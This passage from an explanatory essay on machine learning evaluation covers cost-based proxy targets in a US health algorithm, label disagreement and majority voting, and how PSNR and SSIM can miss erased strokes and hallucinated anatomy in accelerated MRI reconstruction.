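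On either explanation, descriptive labels are a poor substitute for normative ones when applying the rule requires judgment. The organisers of a chess tournament set a time limit in seconds so that nobody has to use discretion, so the clock's reading is correct even if more forgiving readers disagree. A ban on dogs that "appear aggressive" requires whoever enforces it to decide which dogs it covers. A program that takes over this job should learn from people who made that decision knowing its purpose.

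### Cost in place of need

A training target can also replace a value with a fact when no labellers are involved. Many American health systems use algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019; reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*) examines one widely used algorithm. It used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. The health system treated that prediction as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients in the top 3% for the programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration.

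The researchers compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm was fair by its own target, which was cost. Among patients with a middling score, for instance, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. Because all the patients had insurance, Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust or discrimination in dealings with doctors. An algorithm that predicts cost correctly will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

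To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real system would raise the share less, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm has to predict.

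They also trained three new models in the same way on different targets. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Training target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
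| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target and reasonably well on the others, so overall accuracy did little to show how much the choice of target mattered. Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the health system had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

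The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed only the system's target, to a mix of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validity checks would have cleared this algorithm, because cost is easy to measure and the predictions were reliable. That is true of checks that only compare predicted costs with actual costs. The broader check that Cronbach and Meehl proposed, which compares a measure with many other signs of the same thing, would have caught the problem. Obermeyer and his co-authors did something similar when they compared the scores with blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function. Such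 a check may not require many patients' records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the least biased of the three targets from the records of 1,024 patients.

Medical records can show that cost is a poor guide to illness, but whether the sickest patients should come first is a value judgment. The manufacturer had a reasonable case for predicting cost, since saving money was one of the programme's aims. Counting conditions involves a value judgment too, because it gives high blood pressure the same weight as kidney failure. People have to decide what the programme is for before they can say which target is right.

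### When people disagree about values

People who label the same item often disagree, and developers usually keep the majority's answer. This makes sense when the disagreement is noise. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) cites a taxonomy that classifies careless work, ambiguity and missing information as noise, separate from subjective differences.

Collecting more answers is one way to tell careless mistakes from real disagreement, because mistakes tend to cancel out as the number of labellers grows, while real disagreement remains. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as more ratings came in, even though the question sounds like plain logic.

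Another way is to look at people's reasons. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words behind their choice. The labellers disagreed on nearly half of the posts in the training set. They also disagreed on 950 posts in the test set, and in 42.6% of those they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". For these posts, the overlap between two people's highlights (the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked) averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels.

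This suggests that people read the posts in the same way but applied different thresholds. With only three labellers per post and no information about who they were, Muhumuza and colleagues couldn't fully rule out noise or tell cultural differences from personal ones.

They also trained a model on the majority labels. It matched the majority on about 80% of the posts where labellers had agreed and 58% of those where they hadn't. When it mislabelled a post on the line between hate speech and offence, its average confidence was still 71%. A version that learned each labeller's habits separately was less confident on such posts, at about 50%, but it matched the majority less often on the divisive posts overall. This isn't clearly a failure, since the majority's answer on those posts is what is in dispute.

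Majority voting can erase a minority view even when everyone answers carefully. If 20% of labellers hold a different view and five people chosen at random label each item, the minority's answer wins only about 6% of the time. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical method that allows each group of labellers its own right answer. It estimates how often each person answers carelessly and removes those answers without treating the group's shared view as a mistake. In simulations with an 80/20 split, standard methods recovered the majority's answers but lost more of the minority's as the groups diverged, while the new method recovered most of both. Its estimates of how careful each person was correlated with the true values at 0.81, against 0.58 for the closest standard method. However, the simulated groups met the method's assumption that all members of a group hold the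 same view, and real groups do not.

Someone also has to choose the groups for this method, and the obvious choices may not work. In one collection of offensiveness ratings, *Who and What?* (2026) found no lasting effect of any single rater trait, but age and politics mattered in combination. Among strong conservatives, older people found the texts less offensive than younger people did, while the reverse was true among strong liberals. A developer who grouped people by age alone could average out these opposite effects.

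Even a perfect record of who thinks what doesn't settle whose view should count. On a question of fact, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, the views that should count are those of people who are good at finding the answer. On a rule, the decision belongs to whoever has the authority to make and interpret it, and the people who live under it have a claim to be heard. The online workers who judged the invented dress code had no authority over it and didn't live under it. This didn't matter for an experiment, but it would matter if a school applied their verdicts to its pupils.

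Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that people from the communities a post targets help label it. They admit that this exposes those people to more abuse, and that it's unclear who can legitimately speak for a community. Language models would not be a neutral replacement for these labellers. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that the models' answers favour punishing and confronting people who violate social norms more than human respondents' answers do, and that the models' answers vary less.

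Another option is jury learning, which *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) describes as a way to preserve dissenting voices. A model learns to predict how different labellers would answer, and the developer must choose how much weight each group gets in the final verdict. The developer can publish these weights so that the people affected can object. In a majority vote, each group's weight depends instead on who happened to sign up for the work.

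## What do numerical image scores miss in a medical scan?

Whether a patient has had a stroke is a question of fact. But developers usually train the software that helps produce brain scans to match another image as closely as possible across all the pixels. A small stroke covers very few of those pixels, so it has little effect on how closely the images match.

### Filling in a faster scan

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is slow because the scanner builds each image from many separate measurements. Each measurement records how much of a particular striped pattern the image contains. Broad stripes carry the overall shapes, and fine stripes carry edges and small details. Together, the measurements make up k-space, which a standard calculation, the inverse Fourier transform, turns into a picture. The scanner collects k-space line by line, and its hardware limits how fast it can do so, so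 the main way to shorten a scan is to skip lines. A scan accelerated fourfold records about a quarter of the lines.

When lines of data are missing, the standard calculation produces blur and overlapping ghost copies of the anatomy. Engineers have long reduced these by combining signals from several receiver coils. A deep learning model also uses what it has learned from thousands of complete scans about how scans usually look. To train and test the model, developers delete most of the lines from a complete scan, run the model on the rest and compare the result with the image from the full data. The fully sampled scan is the target in training and, in tests on patients the model hasn't seen, the reference standard that testers treat as correct.

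### PSNR and SSIM

Two scores dominate these comparisons. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the mean squared error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(M² / MSE)

where M is the highest brightness in the reference image. If M is 1 and a typical error is 0.01, the MSE is 0.0001 and the PSNR is 40 decibels (dB). Higher is better, and halving the MSE adds about 3 dB.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches instead of single pixels. For one patch of the reconstruction and the matching patch of the reference,

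SSIM = (2ab + c)(2v + d) / ((a² + b² + c)(s² + t² + d))

Here a and b are the average brightness of the two patches, and s and t are their standard deviations, which measure how much brightness varies within each patch. The covariance, v, is high when both patches are bright and dark in the same places, and c and d are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical patches score 1. A program slides a window across the image and averages the scores.

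Faint details have little effect on this score. In one common setting, d is 0.0009 on a scale where the brightest point is 1. Suppose a reference patch has a faint texture with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the model smooths it away completely but keeps the average brightness. Then s and v are 0, and the patch scores 0.0009 / (0.0001 + 0.0009), or 0.9. Losing the entire texture lowers the patch's score by only 0.1, and averaging with the other patches shrinks that loss further.

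### Erasing a stroke

Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculate how much PSNR changes when a lesion disappears. Let f be the fraction of the brain that the lesion occupies, and r the MSE inside the lesion divided by the MSE elsewhere. The overall MSE is a weighted average:

MSE = f × MSE(lesion) + (1 − f) × MSE(elsewhere) = MSE(elsewhere) × (1 + f(r − 1))

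If the model reproduces the lesion as well as everything else, r is 1 and the last bracket equals 1. If the model erases the lesion, r rises and the overall MSE grows by the factor in the bracket. Since PSNR is a logarithm of the MSE,

drop in PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

The main example is a lacunar infarct, a small stroke deep in the brain, with a volume of 100 cubic millimetres. As a sphere, it would be 5.8 mm across, large enough that a specialist would expect to see it. In a brain of 1.4 litres, f is about 0.00007. If erasing the infarct raises r to 100, then f(r − 1) is about 0.007 and the PSNR falls by about 0.03 dB. Making every error in the image 0.35% larger would have the same effect. With the same r, the drop is about 0.15 dB for a 500 cubic millimetre infarct and less than 0.002 dB for a 5 cubic millimetre bleed.

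A PSNR difference of 0.03 dB would show in published results, because researchers usually report two decimal places, so Mai and colleagues aren't quite right to describe it as smaller than the reporting precision. But nobody could tell it apart from the ordinary differences between methods. In one competition described below, the PSNRs of four leading entries spanned 0.19 dB.

The calculation assumes that errors are equally large throughout the rest of the brain and that r is 100, and neither assumption comes from measurements of a real reconstruction. In an image with a PSNR of 40 dB, an r of 100 corresponds to a lesion that differs from its surroundings by 10% of the maximum brightness. If the lesion differed by 30%, r would be 900, and erasing it would lower the PSNR by about 0.27 dB. The 0.03 dB figure is therefore a calculated upper limit for a lesion of this size when r is no more than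 100. The calculation shows that PSNR can barely change when a model loses an infarct, but it doesn't show how often models lose one.

Squared error is also the same whether a pixel is too bright or too dark. Darkening a bright lesion therefore adds as much to the error as an equally large false brightening somewhere harmless. Some developers give lesions extra weight in the loss, which requires knowing where the lesions are in the training scans. None of the studies that Mai and colleagues cite for this approach checked the results with readers (the radiologists or other experts who interpret or rate images).

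### What radiologists made of the high scorers

Two public competitions, both called fastMRI, compared the scores with radiologists' opinions. *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell and colleagues, 2020) reports the first, which used 1,594 knee scans and drew 33 entries. The organisers deleted data from complete scans to imitate fourfold and eightfold acceleration. In each of three tracks, they picked the four entries with the highest SSIM and sent five cases to seven radiologists, who ranked the entries by overall image quality.

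In the eightfold track, the radiologists' favourite also had the best SSIM and PSNR. In a fourfold track that simulated a scanner with a single coil, their favourite had the best SSIM, but the entry they ranked last had the best PSNR. In the main fourfold track, the SSIM scores were nearly tied at 0.927 or 0.928, and three radiologists ranked one entry best while the other four ranked it worst. Knoll and colleagues interpret this as support for SSIM, because the near-identical scores correctly reflected how little the images differed in quality, and the radiologists therefore chose by personal taste.

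Ranking can't reveal a failure that all the entries share. One complete scan showed a small bony growth beneath the cartilage of the knee, but none of the four leading fourfold reconstructions showed it. The leading eightfold entries didn't clearly show a torn meniscus. A conventional method without deep learning also lost the bony growth, so the cause may be the missing data more than the models. Knoll and colleagues suggest a more objective test, in which radiologists diagnose from each reconstruction and the organisers check whether the diagnosis matches the one from the complete scan.

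*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider et al., 2021) describes the second competition, which used brain scans. This time, six radiologists ranked the three entries with the highest SSIM in each of three tracks by how well they showed the abnormality. They judged six cases per track, with the complete scan for comparison. One track used fourfold acceleration and another used eightfold. The third, called Transfer, used fourfold acceleration on scans from manufacturers whose machines had supplied none of the training data.

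In 16 of the 18 cases, the image with the highest SSIM also got the radiologists' best ranking, whereas guessing would have matched in about 6. The organisers saw a similar pattern for PSNR. But one team won all three tracks, so these are not 18 independent tests of SSIM. The other entries had also been eliminated beforehand based on SSIM, so the radiologists could not choose any of them. In the fourfold and eightfold tracks, the radiologists reversed the SSIM order of the runners-up, whose average scores differed by at most 0.002.

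The radiologists also disagreed with each other. The organisers measured their agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are the same. When six readers rank three entries, the entries' rank totals are 6, 12 and 18 if the readers fully agree, and 12 each if their disagreements balance evenly. Without ties, W is the sum of the squared distances of these totals from 12, divided by 72, the sum under full agreement. Totals of 8, 12 and 16, for example, give 32/72, or 0.44. Averaged over cases, W was 0.457 in the fourfold track, 0.386 in the eightfold track and 0.781 in the Transfer track. Random rankings by six people would average about 0.17, so the radiologists shared some preferences in the first two tracks, but not strongly. They agreed most in the Transfer track, where the SSIM scores were furthest apart.

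Images with high scores could still contain hallucinations, meaning plausible content absent from the source. Knoll and colleagues had seen none in the first competition's eightfold entries, but Muckley and colleagues found examples in all three tracks of the second. One image contained a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal, and another had a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. Some models turned an abnormality into something resembling normal anatomy. These images had high SSIM scores. Checking a reconstruction against the lines the scanner recorded can't catch false content that affects only the skipped lines. Several radiologists said that no entry in the eightfold or Transfer tracks would be acceptable, although the eightfold winner had an average SSIM of 0.952.

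SSIM can also penalise a harmless change. The reference images contained noise in the empty air around the head. One team made this background almost black, which lowered its SSIM by about 0.3, to between 0.4 and 0.5. A team in the 2019 competition had instead used a separate model to add background noise back into its images. This brought the images closer to the references but did not make them more useful for diagnosis.

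A reference can also be worse than the reconstruction in ways that readers notice. *Towards Modality- and Sampling-Universal Learning Strategies for Accelerating Cardiovascular Imaging* (2025) reports on a heart-imaging competition in which radiologists rated reconstructions of one view of the aorta above the complete scans used as the reference. SSIM fell as the reconstructions came to look better than the reference. Looking better doesn't prove that they were more accurate, but SSIM would have counted any real improvement on the reference as an error.

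### How often anyone checks

Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and its evaluation. Only 18 (6.8%) recorded both a fidelity metric and a reader assessment on the same data, which is the minimum needed to check whether the two agree. None reported a rank correlation between a pixel-based metric and radiologists' diagnostic assessments of deep learning reconstructions.

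The count of 18 is a minimum, because the reviewers identified metrics from titles, abstracts and index terms and would have missed a PSNR that appeared only in the body of a paper. They found no fidelity metric reported in 39 of the 57 studies with readers, but they consider it implausible that so many studies used none. The true share is probably higher than 6.8%, perhaps much higher.

One clinical study in the review shows how an overall result can hide a small finding. Two radiologists compared a two-minute brain scan, reconstructed with machine learning, with a ten-minute scan in 66 paired examinations. They agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 and rated the overall diagnostic quality about the same. In the remaining case, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The fast scan also used thicker slices (5 mm instead of 4 mm), so the reconstruction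 may not have been the cause.

### A metric trained on radiologists' rankings

Radiologists can't rate every image during training, so some researchers have built metrics that predict their ratings. In *Incorporating Radiologist Knowledge Into MRI Quality Metrics for Machine Learning*, Tang, Eisenmenger and colleagues collected 19,344 rankings of 2,916 pairs of brain images and trained neural networks on them. Mai and colleagues report that the networks predicted the radiologists' rankings with 75.2% and 79.2% accuracy, while the radiologists agreed with each other only 61.5% of the time.

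A network can achieve this without judging images better than a radiologist does. Suppose each pair has one image that most radiologists would prefer, and each radiologist independently picks it 75% of the time. Two radiologists would then both pick it or both reject it 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A program that always picked the preferred image would match each radiologist 75% of the time. Averaging out individual inconsistency could therefore explain most of the gap.

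Radiologists agreed on 70.4% of comparisons when they ranked images, but only 25% when they scored them on a fixed scale. This makes rankings better training data, but they record which image a radiologist prefers, not whether the radiologist could find a lesion in it. Researchers also trained the networks on artificially corrupted images, and nobody has shown that the networks work equally well on the subtler faults of deep learning reconstructions.

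### Scoring an image by what people can find in it

Imaging scientists including Harrison Barrett and Kyle Myers developed another approach, task-based assessment, decades before deep learning reached MRI. They held that an image is good or bad only for a particular purpose. The same reconstruction can be good for measuring a large tumour and bad for finding a small stroke. Task-based assessment therefore scores an image by how well an observer performs a stated diagnostic task with it. Herman, Roca and colleagues (2022) write in *Task-Based Assessment for Neural Networks* that a tester has to specify the task, the observer and the set of images.

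Herman and colleagues tested a neural network that reconstructed brain scans. They added a small, blurred disk to the raw data of some images as an artificial lesion, simulated different accelerations and ran the network. Four people who were not radiologists then looked at pairs of images and chose the one with the disk, 200 times for each condition. Guessing would give 50%. The results for a network trained to minimise MSE were:

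| Acceleration | SSIM | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| None (complete scan) | 1 | 94.5% |
| 2× | 0.901 | 92.8% |
| 3× | 0.910 | 79.9% |
| 4× | 0.825 | 77.6% |
| 5× | 0.805 | 67.6% |

Going from twofold to threefold acceleration slightly improved SSIM, but people missed the disk far more often. SSIM fell sharply only at fourfold, where people did almost as well as at threefold. Anyone choosing the fastest scan before quality drops steeply would pick threefold by SSIM and twofold by the detection test. A network trained on SSIM showed the same pattern.

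Looking at a few sample images wouldn't have settled the matter either. The researchers thought threefold acceleration seemed acceptable in theirs, even for finding the disk. As with the person holding two weights, how well people think they can tell things apart is a poor substitute for testing whether they can.

The test was much simpler than a diagnosis, since the disk was always in the centre and nobody had to search for it. The network also lacked the step that the competition finalists used to keep their output consistent with the recorded measurements. The exact percentages may not carry over to hospital software, but the experiment shows that SSIM can rise while detection gets worse.

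Human tests like this take a lot of time, so researchers also use model observers, which are programs that perform the detection task. In the simplest case, the program knows the lesion's shape and the noise in each pixel is independent. Its detectability score is

d = √(sum of the squared brightness differences) / standard deviation of the noise

If a lesion covers 20 pixels, each 2 units brighter than its surroundings, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4, then d = √(20 × 2²) / 4, or about 2.24. With bell-curve noise, the program gets 94% right in a test with pairs of images. If a reconstruction halves the lesion's brightness and leaves the noise unchanged, d falls to 1.12 and the program gets only 79% right. Unlike the drop in PSNR, this result doesn't depend on how much healthy brain surrounds the lesion.

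Real scans have varying anatomy and noise that is correlated between pixels, so practical model observers, such as the Hotelling observer, also use statistics about the background. *Modeling human observer detection in undersampled magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) reconstruction* (2022) uses a model observer to predict how well people perform detection tasks on accelerated scans made without deep learning. It cites earlier work in which a reconstruction technique greatly improved SSIM but barely improved a Hotelling observer's ability to detect a lesion.

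Mai and colleagues found no model observers in their 263 studies, though their search terms didn't include the usual names for them, so they may have missed some. They suggest that model observers are neglected because they need a description of the lesion and of the background, and both are hard to specify when a learned model has filled in part of the image.

A test for missed strokes also needs scans of people with strokes. The studies in the review named eleven public datasets, none specialising in acute stroke or bleeding in the brain. Experts have labelled thirty kinds of abnormality in the fastMRI brain scans, but bleeding isn't among them and the labels don't separate new infarcts from old ones. Other collections contain recent strokes, but only as finished images, without the raw k-space data that researchers need to simulate a faster scan. A model could therefore lead the public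 rankings before anyone had tested whether a recent stroke remains visible in its images.

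## Why can a scan that looks better be less true?

When a scanner skips measurements, several different images may fit the remaining data equally well. A model can average these images, which keeps the typical error small but produces a blurry result, or it can pick one that looks sharp but may be wrong about the patient. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that some conflict of this kind exists for every measure of error, so a better measure can't remove it.

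### Distortion and perceptual quality

Distortion, the opposite of fidelity, is the average difference between a restored image and the original. The difference can be measured by squared error or any other measure that is zero when the two match.

Blau and Michaeli define perceptual quality without comparing an image to its original. Imagine a judge who sees one image at a time, half of them real and half restored by a program, and guesses which kind each is. The best possible judge is right with probability

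p = 1/2 + d/2

where d is a distance between the two collections of images. It is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they have no images in common. Perceptual quality is perfect when even the best judge is right only half the time. A program could achieve this by ignoring the measurements and showing each patient a random scan of somebody else, though its distortion would be large.

The tradeoff is a constrained minimum:

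P(D) = the smallest possible d, among all methods whose average distortion is at most D

"All methods" includes every possible program, so a better model can get closer to the curve but never past it. Allowing more distortion adds methods without ruling any out, so P(D) can only fall or stay level as D grows. Blau and Michaeli also show that, for most ways of measuring d, the curve is steepest where distortion is lowest, so a small gain in accuracy reduces realism most when distortion is already near its minimum.

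More measurements can shift the curve, and the conflict disappears if the data fully determine the image. A method far from the curve can improve in both respects at once, which may be why radiologists in the second fastMRI competition usually preferred the image with the highest SSIM. Theorists still use the definition. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how Blau and Michaeli added perceptual quality to the classical theory of compression, which had balanced only the amount of data against distortion.

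### A 10% chance of a lesion

Suppose a group of patients all have the same measurements, and 10% of them have a lesion. Let 1 stand for a lesion at full brightness and 0 for healthy tissue.

The average of the possible images is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, a faint smear at a tenth of the lesion's brightness. It is off by 0.9 for patients with the lesion and by 0.1 for the others, so its mean squared error is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, the lowest any estimate can have.

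A program could instead draw an image at random, according to how probable each image is given the data. This is called posterior sampling. Here it shows a sharp lesion 10% of the time. The draw doesn't depend on whether the patient has the lesion, so it shows a lesion that isn't there in 9% of all cases (0.9 × 0.1) and misses a real one in another 9%. Each mistake has a squared error of 1, so the mean squared error is 0.18.

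A third option is always to show the most likely image, which has no lesion.

| Estimate | What the images show | Mean squared error | Best judge's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A faint smear in every image | 0.09 | 100% |
| Most likely image | No lesion in any image | 0.10 | 55% |
| Posterior sample | A sharp lesion in 10% of images | 0.18 | 50% |

Among 1,000 such patients, posterior sampling would on average show 100 lesions, 90 of them false, and miss 90 of the 100 real ones. No individual image would look wrong to a radiologist.

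The error doubles because the true image and an independent sample vary around the same average by the same amount, so their variances add. Blau and Michaeli use this to show that perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the minimum squared error, a loss of about 3 dB in PSNR. Some problems allow a smaller loss. Still, 3 dB is large next to the 0.19 dB that separated four leading fastMRI entries, so a perfect sampler would do badly in a contest judged by PSNR.

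Blau and Michaeli suggest that medical imaging may need low distortion more than realism. That seems right if the alternative is one invented image, but the average isn't safe either, because a reader can easily overlook a lesion shown at a tenth of its brightness. All 100 patients who have the lesion might then go undiagnosed.

Another possibility is to show the reader several samples. Out of 20, about two would contain the lesion, which would show that the data don't determine whether it is there. There is a 12% chance that none would contain it (0.9²⁰). This approach also requires the model to get the 10% right. If it doesn't, a hallucination can appear in the samples with high confidence, as Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) warn in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*.

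### What the measurements leave open

In *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020) split every image into a component that the measurements determine and a null space component that the scanner can't detect.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness 2 and 8, and the scanner records only their sum, 10. The image is then the sum of a measured component, 5 and 5, and a null component, −3 and +3, which sums to zero and so doesn't affect the reading. In a simple MRI scan, the null component is made of the striped patterns in the skipped lines of k-space.

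A program checks a reconstruction by calculating what the scanner would have recorded from it and comparing that with the data. If a model outputs 6 and 6, the check fails because the sum is 12, not the recorded 10. The program can then correct the output to 5 and 5 without knowing the true image. If the model outputs 8 and 2, the sum is 10 and the check passes, even though the bright and dark pixels have swapped places. Detecting that mistake would require the true image. Leaving the null component at zero gives 5 and 5, which adds no invented detail but is also wrong. In a real scan, this error would appear as blur and ghosting.

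Bhadra and colleagues simulated threefold acceleration and trained a U-Net, a type of neural network, on 2,500 images of adult brains. On other adult images, it made smaller errors in the null component than two methods that hadn't learned from other scans, and it recovered fine structures that those methods smoothed away. On images less like its training data, taken of children with epilepsy on different machines, it lost this advantage and added false structures.

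Iagaru and colleagues prove that no model design avoids the problem completely. Suppose two realistic images differ by a detail that barely affects the measurements. A model that accurately reproduces the image with the detail will also add the detail when reconstructing the other image, because the measurements are almost the same. They derive an upper limit on the size of such false details for any model whose outputs are realistic and fit the measurements. They also show that small false details are unavoidable if the model's range of answers is narrow enough.

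Images can even start to look better as the data run out. In *Reconstruct or Generate*, Bubeck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid growing portions of heart scans and had several models fill them in. The images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, became less realistic until about 70% of the scan was missing. Beyond that, they became more realistic again but less faithful to the patient. Bubeck and colleagues think the models had switched to generating plausible hearts based on their training instead of reconstructing the patient's own.

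### Tumours from the training data

In an early demonstration that involved no missing measurements, *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018), Cohen, Luck and Honari trained models to convert one type of MRI image (FLAIR) into another (T1). One of them, CycleGAN, learned from unmatched collections of the two types. It was trained partly to make its outputs statistically similar to the T1 collection, a goal close to Blau and Michaeli's definition of perceptual quality.

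Half of the FLAIR images showed tumours. Cohen and colleagues varied the share of tumour images in the T1 collection across eleven levels, from 0% to 100%, and trained 33 models of three kinds. As that share rose, a separate classifier found tumours in a larger share of CycleGAN's outputs. CycleGAN removed tumours from patients who had them when none of the T1 images showed tumours, and added tumours to healthy brains when all of them did.

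Models trained only to minimise the difference in each pixel altered the images least, but they failed on tumours if their training data contained none. The comparison wasn't quite even, since those models learned from matched pairs of images. The classifier was only 80% accurate, and the scans were synthetic. Cohen and colleagues called their example a caricature, but it shows that realism depends on which collection of images counts as real. Checking the image against measured data, as MRI reconstruction allows, would confine this kind of mistake to the null space.

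### Detecting hallucinations

*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), a review by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), distinguishes harmful hallucinations from benign ones. Its example of a harmful one is a sharpened CT scan that shows two loops of bowel where the patient has one. Radiologists know that a streak across an image comes from the machine, but the second loop doesn't look artificial. A device that makes fewer harmful errors could therefore still lead to worse care if those errors are harder to notice.

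Members of the same FDA group developed a way to find such errors, described in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). A program slides a small window over the reconstruction and a complete reference scan. It compares each pair of patches, starting with broad patterns and moving to finer ones, and flags the patch if the two stop agreeing too early. The researchers set the cut-off using hallucinations they had already identified.

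They first tested a model, trained on smooth images, that sharpens CT images after a fourfold loss of resolution. The method flagged 451 of 12,032 patches in smooth test images and 787 in sharper ones. A more advanced model scored better on the sharper images by PSNR (36.05 dB against 33.72) and SSIM, but the method flagged 901 of its patches. Some of the extra flags may be false alarms. The errors they found in the first model's output included fat that looked like air, which could mislead a radiologist because air in an unexpected place can be a warning sign.

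They also tested four brain scans of children, using the U-Net that Bhadra and colleagues had trained on adults:

| Reconstruction | Acceleration | PSNR | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard calculation | None | 30.54 dB | 1.0% |
| Standard calculation | 2× | 29.23 dB | 11.2% |
| Standard calculation | 3× | 27.67 dB | 30.6% |
| U-Net | 3× | 28.18 dB | 21.9% |
| Conventional smoothing method | 3× | 28.13 dB | 21.4% |

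The U-Net removed some of the errors caused by threefold acceleration but did no better than a method designed by hand, and both did worse than scanning for longer. The last column is better read as the share of patches that disagree with the reference. Kc and colleagues call it a hallucination rate, which is misleading because the detection method also flags obvious ghosting. That is why the standard calculation has the highest rate at threefold acceleration, even though it has no learned expectations that could make it invent anything.

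The method also missed some errors, although it often caught them in neighbouring slices of the same scan. Its main limitation is that it needs a complete scan for comparison, so a developer can use it in testing, but a hospital that takes only the fast scan can't.

In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) tried to detect hallucinations without a reference. This requires labelled examples, and people are poor at labelling hallucinations. When two experts marked hallucinated patches in 50 images, their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the researchers used a diffusion model to produce hallucinations in known places. Some contradicted the measurements, and others were consistent with them, as errors in the null space are. From 1,450 brain images they made 4,350 reconstructions, a third of them without added errors. When two experts tried to tell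 altered images from unaltered ones, they were right 50.5% of the time.

Common metrics did little better, even with the true image available. PSNR gave a hallucinated image a worse score than a clean one 59% of the time when the error contradicted the measurements and 51% when it fitted them. SSIM did so 52% and 40% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Kim and colleagues trained a detector that uses only the reconstruction and the measurements. It scored 91% and 77% on the same two kinds of error, and 73% on real outputs from other restoration models. People labelled those real outputs by hand, so the 73% figure depends on how reliable their labels are.

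The detector can catch some errors that fit the measurements because generated anatomy isn't perfectly realistic. If models improved, it would have fewer flaws to detect. In the lesion example, the 10 correct images of a lesion are identical to the 90 false ones, so a detector could flag all 100 as doubtful but couldn't tell which 10 were correct.

Other researchers look for the places where a model is most likely to go wrong. *CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) uses images with known answers to estimate the normal range of a model's errors, then measures how far its errors exceed that range. In tests on galaxies and ordinary photographs, models with similar accuracy could differ in how much they hallucinated. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) searches for tiny changes to the measurements that cause hallucinations.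 *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (Safari, Eidex and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is still no standard test.

### Do learned expectations help readers?

Whether radiologists find more disease arguably matters more than all this. Ghosting can hide a lesion, and a model that encodes what brains look like may remove the ghosting and leave the lesion visible. Granstedt and colleagues accept that building prior expectations into a reconstruction can help human observers, though it can't add information about the patient. Both points can hold because an ideal observer could extract everything from the raw measurements, but a radiologist can't read k-space and needs a picture.

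Ratings of image quality can't establish whether a scan is accurate, because a convincing hallucination may raise them too. *Accelerating Stroke MRI with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026) compared standard scans with versions reconstructed from half the data. One neuroradiologist, who rated scans from 80 people without knowing which version was which, scored the accelerated ones higher for sharpness and overall quality. A second, who rated scans from 21 people, found no significant difference except more noise in the accelerated versions. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether strokes were as easy to find in the accelerated scans.

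A clinical study quoted by Iagaru and colleagues shows how far image quality ratings and accuracy can differ. The study examined fast brain scans reconstructed with Deep Resolve Boost, a deep learning product. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts. A few artefacts resembled lesions, but other images from the same examination showed no lesion there. The 84.8% figure isn't a hallucination rate, because the faster scanning may have caused some of the artefacts, and many may have been harmless or easy to recognise.

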